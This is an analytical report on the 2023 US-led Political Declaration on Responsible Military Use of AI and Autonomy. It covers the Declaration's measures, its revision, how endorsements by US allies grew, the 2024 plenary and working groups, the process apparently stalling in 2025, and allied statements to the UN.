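# How US allies took up the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy

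## The Declaration and the growth of its endorsement list

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* is a two-page, non-binding text on how armed forces should develop, deploy and use artificial intelligence (AI). The United States launched it on 16 February 2023, revised it that November and asked other governments to endorse it. Fifty-eight states had endorsed it by the end of 2024. Most of the early endorsers were US allies, meaning states that have a defence treaty with the United States or that Washington has formally designated major non-NATO allies. The other early endorsers were partners and neutral states such as Austria.

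The United States launched the Declaration in The Hague, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits to bring governments together with companies, researchers and civil society, and later ones took place in Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña in 2026. Each summit has produced its own non-binding document, which is separate from the Declaration but easy to confuse with it. At The Hague, 57 governments agreed on a REAIM "call to action", according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note published for the American Society of International Law. China joined that call but did not endorse the Declaration.

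### What the text covers and what endorsing it involves

Before the Declaration, diplomats discussed military AI mainly as a question about lethal autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and engage targets without further human action. The Declaration covers much more. Steene and Jenks (2023) examine each of its measures in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons policy, helped to develop the text, while Chris Jenks, a law-of-war adviser to the US Army, was not involved. Its central term, "military AI capabilities", covers weapons, decision support systems (software that helps commanders and officials to decide), the merging of intelligence data, payroll, and the selection of people for promotion, and they insist that it is not a euphemism for autonomous weapons.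 Breaking Defense, a defence news site, gave the American Project Maven and the Israeli Gospel, which help to designate targets for strikes, as examples of such capabilities.

The Declaration's breadth makes it easy to join, because even a state with no autonomous weapons, or with hardly any army, has some software it can promise to test properly.

The November 2023 text has ten measures, lettered A to J. Endorsing states hold that every state should:

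- A: ensure that its military organisations adopt and implement the principles;
- B: take steps such as legal reviews to keep its use of military AI consistent with international law, above all international humanitarian law (the law that governs conduct in armed conflict), and consider how AI could improve compliance with that law and the protection of civilians;
- C: have senior officials oversee the development and deployment of capabilities with high-consequence applications, weapons included;
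- D: take proactive steps to minimise unintended bias;
- E: ensure that the relevant personnel exercise appropriate care in developing, deploying and using military AI;
- F: make the methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation behind its systems transparent to its own defence personnel, and open to audit by them;
- G: train the people who use a system, or approve its use, to understand its capabilities and limits and to resist automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without thinking;
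- H: give each capability an explicit, well-defined use and engineer it for that use;
- I: test safety, security and effectiveness rigorously within those uses and over the whole life cycle, and monitor systems that go on learning in case critical safety features degrade;
- J: put safeguards against failure in place, such as the ability to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour.

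Much depends on the Declaration's qualifiers, and six of the ten measures (B, C, E, G, I and J) contain the word "appropriate" or "appropriately". Steene and Jenks explain that testing should be stricter where a failure would have worse consequences, which in practice leaves each government to assess its own risks. They add that measure C applies to development and deployment but not to use, and that measure F gives nobody outside a state's defence establishment a right to see anything. Their reading is American and was written partly to promote the Declaration, and other endorsing states are free to interpret the words differently.

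A government endorses the Declaration by telling the United States that it supports the text. Endorsement is a political commitment and creates no legal duty. Steene and Jenks stress that the Declaration neither adds to nor alters states' obligations under international law. Its ten measures are things that states "should" do, but it also sets out six commitments that endorsing states "will" carry out. They will implement the measures, make their commitment public and release "appropriate information" about their implementation, and support other efforts towards responsible and lawful use. They will also continue discussions among themselves, promote the measures and refine or add to them, and press the rest of the world to take them up.

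The promise to release information is the most likely of the six to leave evidence an outsider could check. It has no reporting format, deadline or body to receive reports, and each government decides what information is appropriate to release.

### The revision of 2023

The February version set out twelve practices that extended principles adopted by the Pentagon in 2020 and NATO in 2021 to a wider group of states. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* noted that on 30 October 2023, more than eight months after the launch, Washington had still not announced any endorsing states. In *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), Michael Depp, then a researcher at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wrote that the first draft's main failing was that the United States was "largely speaking alone".

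Depp attributes most of the changes that followed to haggling over single words. For example, the February text called for "deliberate steps" against bias, which became "proactive steps" in November. Depp takes this to mean that states should fix bias before it appears. Steene and Jenks offer a simpler explanation, noting that "deliberate steps" is the Pentagon's phrase and "proactive steps" is NATO's. On this point at least, the revision replaced American wording with wording the NATO allies had already agreed. The new text also called for development methods to be transparent as well as auditable, and mentioned automation bias for the first time. Depp is wrong to say that the revision dropped the commitment to keep discussing and promoting the measures, because both promises are among the six commitments.

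A far more important deletion concerned nuclear weapons. The February text said states should "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to" decisions on the use of nuclear weapons, which the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* treated as a central proposal. The November text does not mention nuclear weapons. According to Depp, many of the states that later endorsed were reluctant to constrain such weapons in a text because they thought that doing so would legitimise them. Palayer and Bruun (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), give the same explanation but cite Depp for it, so they are not an independent source. The explanation is plausible because Austria, Ireland and Malta,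 which all endorsed in the first two weeks, are parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons.

Deleting the passage on human control of nuclear decisions gave up little in November 2023, because it would have committed no further nuclear power. The only nuclear-armed states on the list were the United States, Britain and France, which had already promised in a joint statement to keep humans in control of such decisions. Depp grants that US policy stayed the same, but he objects that few uses of AI are more consequential than nuclear command and control, and that the passage would have made it harder for endorsing states to take unnecessary risks there. His objection gained some force later in 2024, when Israel joined. He had named Israel, India and Pakistan as nuclear-armed states that had made no statement on human control.

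The effect of deleting the nuclear passage is harder to measure. Thirty-one governments publicly endorsed the revised text as soon as it was ready, after none had backed the old one. But American diplomats had also had nearly nine months to persuade them, other wording had changed, and the announcement came in the week of Britain's AI Safety Summit, when governments were looking for things to announce. Depp names no state that refused the February version because of the nuclear passage. The deletion probably helped with some of the neutral states, but it is much less likely to have been decisive for NATO members, whose alliance relies on nuclear deterrence.

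Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons had a different complaint about the declaration's substance. An official of Stop Killer Robots, the main coalition for such a treaty, called the February text "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and an attempt to undermine the treaty effort. The November revision did not address this complaint and was no more binding than the February text. A State Department official told Breaking Defense that the United States was not trying to bypass the UN talks on autonomous weapons, and argued that disagreement there was no reason to delay progress elsewhere.

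### Counting the endorsing states

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the first supporters in London on 1 November 2023. Published counts for that day differ because some writers include the United States and others do not. Steene and Jenks give 32 states. Fox Business's *US initiative for 'responsible' military use of AI picks up support* gives Harris's figure as 31 nations, while the headline of CNAS's *The US and 30 Other Nations Agree to Set Guardrails* counts the United States among the 31. The most likely count is 31 nations plus the United States, since that matches the 32 given by an official who worked on the text.

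The most reliable count dates from 13 November 2023, when a U.S. State Department press release, *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), named all 45 other endorsing states. Later totals come largely from officials' remarks. A Pentagon news report of 22 November, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023), gives a total of 47 but does not specify whether that includes the United States. In January 2024, Michael Horowitz, then a deputy assistant secretary of defense, gave the total as "51 now, including the United States" (DefenseScoop, *US eyes first multinational meeting to implement new 'responsible AI' declaration*, 2024).

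The total reached 54 at the plenary meeting of endorsing states, held at the University of Maryland on 19 and 20 March 2024. CISSM's *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI* (2024), an account by the university centre that co-hosted the plenary, reports that one state joined during the meeting. Just beforehand, Breaking Defense had reported 53 endorsing states, compared with 46 the previous November. The 46 included the United States, so the 54 very probably does too. Two months later, however, Paul Dean of the State Department spoke of "we and now 54 partners", which would leave the United States out of the 54, and a moment afterwards of 54 endorsing states in all (*Digital Press Briefing with Paul Dean*, U.S. State Department, 2024). The last two totals are "almost 60", given by Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks in DefenseScoop's *Nearly 60 militaries now endorse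 U.S.-launched pledge on 'responsible AI'* (2024), and 58, given in the SIPRI yearbook.

| Date | Published count | United States counted? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | 31 others, or 32 states | No in the 31, yes in the 32 | Fox Business; Steene and Jenks |
| 13 November 2023 | 45 others | No (46 with it) | U.S. State Department |
| 22 November 2023 | 47 | Not stated | Vergun |
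| January 2024 | 51 | Yes | DefenseScoop |
| Mid-March 2024 | 53 | Yes, by comparison with 46 in November | Breaking Defense |
| 19–20 March 2024 | 54 | Not stated, very probably yes | CISSM |
| 29 October 2024 | "almost 60" | Not stated | DefenseScoop |
| End of December 2024 | 58 | Not stated | Palayer and Bruun |

Thirty-one states besides the United States endorsed the Declaration on the first day, and the number had reached 45 by 13 November 2023. Those 45 make up 79 per cent of the states other than the United States that had endorsed by the end of 2024 if the final count of 58 includes the United States, and 78 per cent if it does not. Only twelve or thirteen more joined in the thirteen and a half months after 13 November, and the pace slowed over that period, with about eight joining before the plenary and about four in the nine months after it. Depp wrote in March 2024 that American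 diplomacy had almost doubled the original number, which is a generous description of a rise from 32 to 54, and 14 of those 22 additions came within twelve days of Harris's speech.

Most of the states on the list endorsed the Declaration together, which suggests that their governments had agreed to do so with Washington before the launch. The list did not grow as a norm might spread, with each new endorsement drawing in others.

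The latest total is still 58. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), the SIPRI yearbook's survey of 2025, mentions the Declaration among existing initiatives on military AI and reports no new endorsements or withdrawals. This is only weak evidence that no state has left, because the Declaration has no procedure for withdrawal and a government that lost interest could stop mentioning it.

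### Who joined, who came late and who stayed out

Of the 45 states named on 13 November 2023, 32 were US allies. They included 28 of the 30 NATO members other than the United States. The other four were Japan, South Korea, Australia and Morocco. Britain, Canada, Australia, Germany and France had endorsed the Declaration on the first day, and Australian ministers made their own announcement on 3 November in *Australia joins declaration on safe and responsible artificial intelligence in the military* (Australian Government, 2023). The 13 states that were not allies included Singapore, Ireland, Liberia, Malawi, San Marino and Sweden, which joined NATO the following March.

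The 45 states on the list in November 2023 were mostly the "usual suspects", though American officials liked to stress that the list went beyond them. NATO members alone made up 62 per cent, and no Latin American or Caribbean state had endorsed the Declaration. Later endorsements widened the group. The Dominican Republic had joined by late March 2024, and by May, according to Dean, every UN regional group was represented.

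Norway and Poland were the two NATO members missing from the list in November. Norway had still not endorsed the Declaration in late March 2024, when Depp urged Washington to give priority to it and to the Philippines, a treaty ally where the United States hoped to base autonomous systems. Poland's absence in November need not have meant disagreement, since it had co-sponsored the American draft articles on autonomous weapons at the UN talks only six months earlier.

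A few allies endorsed the Declaration late. New Zealand did so in early 2024, according to its foreign ministry's policy page *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Bahrain, a major non-NATO ally, had joined by mid-March, as had Ukraine, a partner at war that was already experimenting with AI-guided attack drones. Israel joined between late March and late October of that year, and its submission to the UN secretary-general's 2025 report on military AI said it had "recently endorsed" the Declaration. Panama and Ethiopia were also among the later endorsers.

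The large military powers outside the American alliance system did not endorse the Declaration. China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, India and Pakistan were all absent from the list in March 2024. Some machine-written web pages wrongly list China as an endorser. Dean told reporters in May 2024 that the group did not include China, and Wang, in *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join*, had noted its absence when the State Department published the names. Analysts cited by Wang thought Beijing was more interested in multilateral discussion than in limiting its own military options. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, saw the absence of such countries as the Declaration's main weakness. He told Fox News that the endorsing states were a voluntary "hodgepodge" and that the countries whose military AI should cause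 the most worry were missing.

That criticism is fair if the purpose was to restrain rivals, but the list is more useful as a measure of where US allies stood. It shows which governments were willing to publicly back an American text on military AI. Within two weeks, these included nearly all of NATO and the main allies in East Asia. Endorsement is still an imperfect sign of political alignment. Austria endorsed the Declaration even though it had joined Brazil and Chile in 2018 in proposing negotiations on a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, and the United States opposes such an instrument.

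The list does not show whether states changed their practices. NATO's members had adopted very similar principles in 2021, so most of the allies could endorse the Declaration without changing any procedures. Depp made the general point in March 2024 that when only those who already agree sign up, they are writing down an existing norm. Nobody checked what a state did before or after it joined, so a ministry that had run legal reviews of new weapons for decades would appear on the list in the same way as one that had never held any.

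## The March 2024 plenary and the three working groups

Steene and Jenks presented the Declaration as the "beginning of a process" in which endorsing states would meet regularly from early 2024. The first meeting was the plenary at the University of Maryland. Attendance is better evidence of allied interest than endorsement alone, because each government had to find officials who dealt with military AI and send them for two days.

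### The plenary

The State Department and the Pentagon organised the meeting, and the university's Center for International and Security Studies (CISSM) co-hosted it. CISSM counted 161 representatives from 60 countries, some of them online. Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* divides the 60 into 46 states that had endorsed the Declaration, including the United States, and 14 observers that had not. Turnout exceeded the forecast of a State Department official, who a week earlier had expected "over 100 participants from at least 42 countries", according to Breaking Defense's *40-plus countries convening next week to thrash out ‘responsible AI’*. About eight endorsing states sent nobody.

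Neither CISSM nor Breaking Defense lists the countries that attended, but at least 35 US allies had endorsed the Declaration by then, leaving at most 18 other endorsing states besides the United States. Even if all 18 attended, at least 27 allies must have attended too.

The agenda was as broad as the Declaration, covering unmanned weapons, battle networks, generative AI, and software for logistics, maintenance and personnel. The delegates were military officers and civilians, and some of the civilians came from science and technology agencies. The State Department official thought the invitation alone had done some good, because governments had to work out which of their agencies should be represented. That may have been a real step for a country with little military AI, but it was not much of one for Britain or France.

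The Pentagon supplied much of the material. The agenda included its ethical principles for AI, adopted during Donald Trump's first term, and its Responsible AI Toolkit, an online guide for officials released in November 2023. Matthew Kuan Johnson, the toolkit's chief architect, took delegates through it and answered questions. Madeline Mortelmans, an acting assistant secretary of defense, gave the second day's keynote. She told Breaking Defense that the United States was not imposing its standards on countries with other strategic cultures and institutions, and that it could learn from others, especially Ukraine. Days later, Johnson said allied nations had been very positive about the toolkit and the Pentagon's readiness to share such material, though he was describing the reception of his own work. No allied government is on record as having adopted the toolkit after the plenary.

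CISSM reports that "numerous states" also gave briefings on the policies and practices they were developing to implement the measures. It names Ukraine and two US allies, South Korea and the Netherlands. The briefings are evidence that both allies had work to present a few months after endorsing the text, but CISSM does not report what that work was or whether it had begun before the Declaration.

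Unintended bias came up repeatedly over the two days. According to CISSM's account, some bias in data is unavoidable, and in a military system it can lead to discrimination or cause the system to mistake non-combatants for combatants, with deadly results.

### Who led the working groups

The endorsing states set up three working groups to work out the details over the following year. Akin's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), a law firm's summary, lists Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States as the countries that were to chair them.

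| Working group | Leaders in March 2024 | Measures | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance | United States and Bahrain | H, I, J | Defined uses, testing, safeguards against failure |
| Accountability | Canada and Portugal | E, F, G | Appropriate care, auditable documentation, training |
| Oversight | Austria | B, C, D | Legal review, senior officials' supervision, unintended bias |

Measure A, on adopting and implementing the principles, has no working group of its own. In a sense all three groups were working on it, but none was specifically assigned to find out whether armed forces had adopted any of the principles.

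The United States took the most technical subject, assurance, and led that working group with Bahrain. Mortelmans said the Americans had a "particular comparative advantage" in assurance. Mallory Stewart, the assistant secretary of state who opened the plenary, warned that even defining a system's use is easy to get wrong, and pointed to lawyers fined for filing briefs in which ChatGPT had invented the cases. Officials did not explain publicly why Bahrain was the co-leader. It is a major non-NATO ally and had endorsed the Declaration only within the previous four months.

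Canada and Portugal, both NATO allies, led the group on accountability. The clearest account of its task is *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, by the Canadian legal scholar Leah West (2024), who wrote it to support Canada's leadership of the group, with funding from a programme of Canada's defence ministry. Much of the difficulty lay in measure E, which asks personnel to exercise "appropriate care". West points out that the phrase is not a standard in international humanitarian law or international criminal law. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does use it, and requires appropriate care from people who authorise, direct or operate such weapons.

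West proposes that it should require commanders and operators to make a conscious decision about an AI system in context, drawing on what the system does, their training on it, their knowledge of the target and surroundings, and the law. She argues that existing rules on the responsibility of commanders and states can deal with unlawful harm caused by AI. She thinks the remaining task is to define what commanders need before relying on a system for which they will be legally liable, and her answer is predictability, training and discipline. She recommends that Canada write these into its military doctrine. The paper shows that an ally's defence ministry was funding serious thought about the measures, but the opinions are West's own, and neither Canada nor the working group publicly adopted them.

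Austria, which is neutral, led the oversight group alone at first. Germany joined as co-chair before mid-April 2025. In a submission to the UN secretary-general that spring, Austria described itself as co-chair and wrote that the two countries had been "facilitating the sharing of best practices" on problems and policies in the field. Germany recorded its endorsement of the Declaration in its own submission.

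Of the six countries that led a group at some point, three were NATO allies of the United States, one was a major non-NATO ally and one was neutral. Britain, the Netherlands and South Korea led none, although they had some of the strongest claims to do so, since all three had endorsed the Declaration early and the Dutch and South Koreans had started REAIM. They were probably busy with the REAIM summit in Seoul that September, as Palayer and Bruun list all three among its hosts. Their not leading a group is therefore poor evidence that they lacked enthusiasm for the Declaration, but it does mean that the process relied on the United States and a handful of mostly smaller military powers.

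### What the testing measure would require

Measure I illustrates how much work the assurance group had taken on. The text published by the U.S. State Department calls for "appropriate and rigorous testing" within a capability's defined uses and over its whole life cycle. Suppose an army wants software that picks out armoured vehicles in drone video and flags them to an officer as possible targets. Somebody has to turn each of the measure's requirements into a number or a procedure before the army can apply them to that software.

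The army first has to define how it will use the software. Software that recognises tanks in open desert may do badly in a snow-covered town full of lorries, so the approval has to specify terrain, weather, cameras and types of vehicle, and the tests have to match. The army must also decide which mistakes matter most. Marking a bus as a tank could get civilians killed, but a single accuracy score counts that error the same as missing a tank.

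The army then has to decide how much testing is enough. If the software may wrongly mark no more than 1 per cent of civilian vehicles, the army needs about 300 trials in a row without such a mistake to be 95 per cent confident that it meets the limit, because software with a 1 per cent error rate would pass all 300 just under 5 per cent of the time. A limit of 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 trials. The trials also have to be independent, so 300 frames of the same bus count as little more than one trial.

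A software update can invalidate the results of these trials. If the manufacturer retrains the software every month, the army needs a rule for when to repeat the whole set of trials and when a smaller check on critical safety features is enough. It also has to decide whether to test the software alone or together with the officer who reviews its suggestions. Testing them together is closer to real use, but it raises the problem of automation bias, which was assigned to the accountability group.

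Steene and Jenks's principle that testing should be stricter where failure would be worse helps to rank systems by risk but sets no threshold for any of them. A rich ally with its own test ranges can settle these matters alone, but a small one might have gained a good deal from a common test plan, or from an agreement that allies buying the same system would accept each other's results. Johnson raised much the same problem after the plenary when he asked how governments could get from high-level principles to benchmarks and metrics that would let them "demonstrate" that they were following those principles.

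### What the groups produced

The groups had about a year before the second plenary, which was due in 2025 at a place still to be chosen. American officials wanted the plenary to become an annual event, hosted by a different endorsing state each time. Between plenaries, smaller sets of countries would hold exchanges, workshops and wargames, then report to the next plenary, which would draw lessons from them and set the following year's agenda.

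The next public event on record is a side event at the United Nations on 29 October 2024, subtitled "Delivering Concrete Solutions". UN Web TV has a 72-minute recording and a short description, which mentions expert exchanges, sharing best practices and capacity-building but no finished document. Palayer and Bruun, who cite the event, write that the groups' tasks also include developing technical standards.

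No standard, model policy or report by any of the three groups has come to light, nor have dates or minutes of their meetings. Austria's remark about sharing best practices is the strongest evidence that at least one group did some work after the plenary. In its submission to the same UN exercise, Canada wrote about accountability, human oversight and the need for common standards among allies, but mentioned neither the Declaration nor the group it had co-led. The submission is only two pages long and nobody had asked for a progress report, so the omission does not prove that the group was idle. But if the group had produced results, Canada would have had an obvious reason to mention them there.

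The lack of published results is partly due to how Washington designed the process. The talks were between governments and behind closed doors, which Stewart regarded as their main value. She told Breaking Defense that the UN brings together all countries on all issues, and that conferences like REAIM include activists and other non-governmental groups. The Declaration gave governments somewhere to discuss "the challenges that they're experiencing" with military AI. Her argument is reasonable, since a defence ministry is unlikely to admit in front of campaigners and journalists that its targeting software failed a test, and officials from a country new to the subject may prefer to ask basic questions in private.

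But much of the expertise is outside government, which is why the United Nations secretary-general's report *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2025) argues for involving companies, academics and civil society. It also records a concern that initiatives of this kind, including the Declaration, did not take every affected state's views into account. Stewart said the plenary's organisers had chosen a university over "a more traditional diplomatic setting" because of its technical work on AI, and a researcher from the university and a member of Congress spoke there. Breaking Defense and CISSM describe no comparable role for outsiders in the working groups, which West says consisted of endorsing and observer states.

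Keeping the discussions private was defensible, but the groups could still have published their results. The assurance group could have released a model test plan without revealing which government had admitted to which failure, much as the Pentagon had put its toolkit online. Endorsing states had promised to release "appropriate information" about implementation. Without published results, outsiders cannot tell whether a group spent a year drafting common standards or held only a couple of video calls.

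### The halt in 2025

The second plenary, expected in 2025, does not appear to have taken place. *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, published in the online law and policy journal Just Security in February 2026, mentions one plenary and the creation of the working groups, and says that "the process stopped" with the change of administration in 2025. A later Just Security article, *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), says that the United States "has suspended its efforts" despite considerable support among like-minded states. "Suspended" leaves more room for a revival than "stopped", but neither article gives a date or cites an official announcement, so the choice of word probably reflects the writers' judgement more than any decision they knew of.

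The new administration did not immediately disown the Declaration either. In its 2025 submission to the secretary-general, the United States presented the Declaration as an American achievement, called its ten measures "foundational" and counted 58 states that had endorsed it and "joined this forum" as of March 2025. The UN report's annex of replies received by 11 April has no American entry, which suggests that Washington sent the text after that date. The submission does not mention a future plenary or the working groups. It does not explicitly state that the United States still endorses the Declaration, but a government that had dropped the text would be unlikely to cite it as proof of its leadership. No later official statement reaffirming or withdrawing American support has surfaced, and neither Just Security article reports a withdrawal.

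At the 2025 UN consultations on autonomous weapons, Austria (2025) also still named the Declaration among the processes it supported. Such support could not keep the working groups going by itself, because the Declaration has no secretariat and Washington had convened the plenary, supplied much of its content and led the most technical group. CNAS (2023) had warned that without significant American effort the Declaration "could easily die on the vine". The other five governments that had led groups could have called a meeting, since nothing in the text reserves that role for the United States, but there is no public sign that any did.

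## What allied governments said in support

Allied governments that mentioned the Declaration in official documents usually gave it only a sentence or two. Several recorded their endorsement without giving a reason, and those that promised further support did so in general terms.

### Australia and Britain

The Australian Government gave its reasons in a release on 3 November 2023, within two days of endorsing the Declaration. The release highlighted three of the Declaration's aims: keeping military AI consistent with international law, training people adequately and putting safeguards in place. Penny Wong, the foreign minister, linked the decision to Australia's efforts to shape a region and a world that are "stable, prosperous, secure and respectful of sovereignty". Richard Marles, the defence minister, spoke more generally about responsible use of AI in civilian and military life. The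 ministers promised to work with international partners to keep future developments in line with the principles, but they announced no new test, review or rule for Australia's own forces.

A defence official may have offered a different reason a year later. On 29 October 2024 Paul Robards, the Australian Defence Department's chief data integration officer, told DefenseScoop at a Pentagon forum that "signing up to that international, responsible AI and military blueprint" was part of building trust with partners and allies. He went on to discuss AUKUS, Australia's security partnership with Britain and the United States. DefenseScoop took him to mean the Declaration, but he may have meant the "Blueprint for Action", which the REAIM summit in Seoul had produced seven weeks earlier and which Australia had also joined.

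A House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems asked how the British government planned to become a leader in setting responsible standards. The defence ministry replied in February 2024, and *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (UK Government, 2024) does not mention the Declaration. It lists the REAIM summit in The Hague, NATO's AI strategy and the AI Partnership for Defense, a group of 16 like-minded countries that includes the United States. The Earl of Minto, a defence minister, did not name the Declaration either when he answered for the government in the Lords on 19 April 2024, a month after the plenary (*Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate*, Parallel Parliament, 2024).

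The ministry probably left out the Declaration because it thought the document added little to the ethical principles for defence AI that Britain had published in June 2022. The ministry promised the Lords it would put those principles into practice, and in November 2024 it issued detailed instructions to its staff on how to apply them. The committee's focus on weapons does not explain the omission, because the REAIM summit covered military AI as broadly as the Declaration does.

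In its April 2025 submission to the United Nations, *United Kingdom perspectives on the opportunities and challenges to international peace*, the UK Government welcomed "progress made" through the REAIM summits and the Declaration in understanding the opportunities and risks of military AI. It did not describe that progress or promise to do anything further under the Declaration.

### The Netherlands, South Korea and Canada

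The Dutch and the South Koreans had their own summits to promote, and Washington launched the Declaration on the last day of the first one. In *What does global military AI governance need?*, Javadi and Onderco (2024) argue that the launch surprised the organisers. They also suggest that the summit's call to action left the Declaration out partly to keep China's support. They cite no official for either point, and the organisers may just have finished most of their text before the launch.

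In its submission of 7 April 2025 to the UN secretary-general, the Dutch government described its work on REAIM in three paragraphs and covered the Declaration in one sentence. In that sentence it said that the Netherlands had endorsed the Declaration, but gave no reason and made no pledge.

At the Seoul REAIM summit in September 2024, South Korean officials said the summit's new document covered much of the same ground as the American declaration, according to Dawn's *South Korea summit announces 'blueprint' for using AI in military* (2024). Dawn also reported that the summit aimed to continue discussions among many kinds of participants, "not dominated by a single nation or entity". This suggests that South Korea had few objections to the Declaration's content but saw a need for a forum that the United States did not run. In 2025 South Korea told the UN that the Declaration, the REAIM summits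 and the UN's own talks were "mutually reinforcing and complementary".

Canada gave no reason for endorsing the Declaration in its 2025 submission to the UN, although it had co-led the accountability group.

### The national submissions of 2025

The General Assembly had asked governments for their views on military AI other than lethal autonomous weapon systems. The annex to the United Nations report of June 2025 contains replies from 13 allies known to have endorsed the Declaration, ten of which mentioned it. Australia and Canada replied too late for the annex. Australia's reply of 7 August, *Australia's Submission to the UN Secretary-General's Report* (Australian Government, 2025), also mentioned the Declaration.

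| Ally | What it told the UN about the Declaration | Further support |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Endorsed it and is "actively engaged" in implementing it | Will help to implement it and broaden support for it |
| Japan | "Strongly supports" it | Expects more states to join |
| Lithuania | Is "highly supportive" of it | Encourages more states to join |
| Israel | Recently endorsed it | Looks forward to joining future meetings |
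| Australia | Counts it among the "preeminent forums" | Recommends that states take part in it |
| Italy | "Values" it and summarises several measures | None stated |
| New Zealand | Joined in 2024 and considers building norms important | None stated |
| South Korea | Sees it as complementing REAIM and UN talks | None stated |
| United Kingdom | Welcomes progress made through it | None stated |
| Greece, Netherlands | Endorsed it | None stated |
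| Canada, Finland, France, Spain | Do not mention it | None stated |

The European Union also replied, calling the Declaration a "valuable contribution" and noting that all its member states had endorsed it. Poland was not on the November 2023 list, so it must have joined by the time of the EU's reply.

The Declaration's absence from a reply could mean different things. France did not mention it, but France also left out REAIM and even the Paris Declaration on human control of AI-enabled weapons, which had come out of its own summit two months earlier. It instead set out French principles and called for a single international framework. Spain's omission is more significant because Spain did list the two REAIM documents it had endorsed. It was about to host the next REAIM summit and had good reason to promote that process. For practical guidance, it pointed to NATO's toolkit for responsible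 AI.

Japan's reply has more substance than most. Japan repeated measure H almost word for word, writing that states should ensure that military AI capabilities have "explicit, well-defined uses" and are engineered to fulfil them. It also cited a July 2024 defence ministry policy that names seven fields for using AI, from identifying targets to office work, and calls human involvement essential. The ministry, however, took its main concepts for reducing risks such as bias and misuse from Japan's AI guidelines for business. Japan supported voluntary efforts because it wanted to reduce risks without hampering research, and because it feared that singling out particular AI technologies as a problem would have a "chilling effect" on civilian innovation.

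Lithuania gave a more strategic reason. It saw responsible military AI as a way to strengthen national security and help states meet their legal duties. It also warned against excessive restrictions on AI, especially if "irresponsible States" refused to accept any. A voluntary text suits a small country next to Russia that wants common standards but does not want to be bound by rules Russia has not accepted.

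Israel and Italy summarised different parts of the Declaration. Israel listed legal reviews (measure B), appropriate care by personnel (E) and supervision by senior officials (C). Italy listed the reduction of bias (D), rigorous testing (I) and safeguards against unintended consequences (J). Israel presented its list as examples, so it was not rejecting the measures it left out. But its submission does not mention the Declaration's measures on testing, audits and the ability to switch a system off, which matter a great deal for targeting software such as Gospel.

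### Does a voluntary text help or delay a treaty?

Several allies that backed the Declaration had already sided with the United States in separate UN talks on autonomous weapons. In 2023 Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea joined it in proposing draft articles based on existing international humanitarian law. Under the proposal, a weapon that by its nature cannot be used lawfully is already illegal, and states should take measures to keep other autonomous weapons within the law and hold people accountable for their use.

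Britain made the fullest case against a new treaty. The UK Government's *Input to UN Secretary-General's Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* argued that existing law has no gap concerning autonomy, and that international norms are the best way to show how autonomous weapons can be used lawfully. Ministers also feared that hostile states would ignore a treaty while using it to hold back law-abiding countries. Minto told the Lords that a swift agreement would be "a gift to our adversaries", according to Parallel Parliament. The government also refused to adopt a definition of autonomous weapons, because campaigners tended to treat any official definition as the starting point for a ban.

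Ministers' point about adversaries is weaker than they made it sound. A voluntary text restrains a hostile state even less than a treaty would, and its main attraction for Britain is that it leaves Britain free too. Britain also insisted that every country likely to develop such weapons should help negotiate any rules, and that the talks should continue by consensus, which gives Russia a veto. Russia told the United Nations in 2025 that it saw no convincing grounds for new restrictions on AI-based weapons and that even voluntary rules on "responsible" use were premature.

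South Korea considered binding rules premature while governments lacked a shared understanding of what responsible military AI is. On this view, a voluntary text can be a step towards a treaty, and the UN report records the suggestion that norms and principles could later become the basis of legal commitments. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research has credited REAIM and the Declaration with raising awareness and serving as "incubators for policy action".

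Supporters of a treaty worry that governments will point to a voluntary text as proof that they are already acting. When Washington launched the Declaration, Stop Killer Robots immediately accused the US of undermining the treaty effort. Mexico raised a related objection in its 2025 submission, arguing that without clear legal rules, nobody should read the word "responsible" as tacit acceptance of autonomous, AI-enabled military capabilities. It wanted negotiations on a binding instrument on autonomous weapons. Javadi and Onderco think voluntary talks can lead towards a convention, but they prefer REAIM because it includes companies, researchers and China. They see the Declaration as a way for Washington to build a coalition against China.

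Austria and Italy still wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons after endorsing the Declaration, which suggests that it was not drawing governments away from a treaty. In April 2025, while co-chairing the oversight group, Austria repeated that it wanted a legally binding instrument on these weapons. It saw no contradiction with the Declaration, because it treated autonomous weapons as a specific issue within the much wider subject of military AI. In 2025, Italy, a NATO ally that had endorsed the Declaration in November 2023, favoured a new protocol to the UN convention on certain conventional weapons. The protocol would prohibit autonomous weapons incapable of complying with humanitarian law and regulate the rest.

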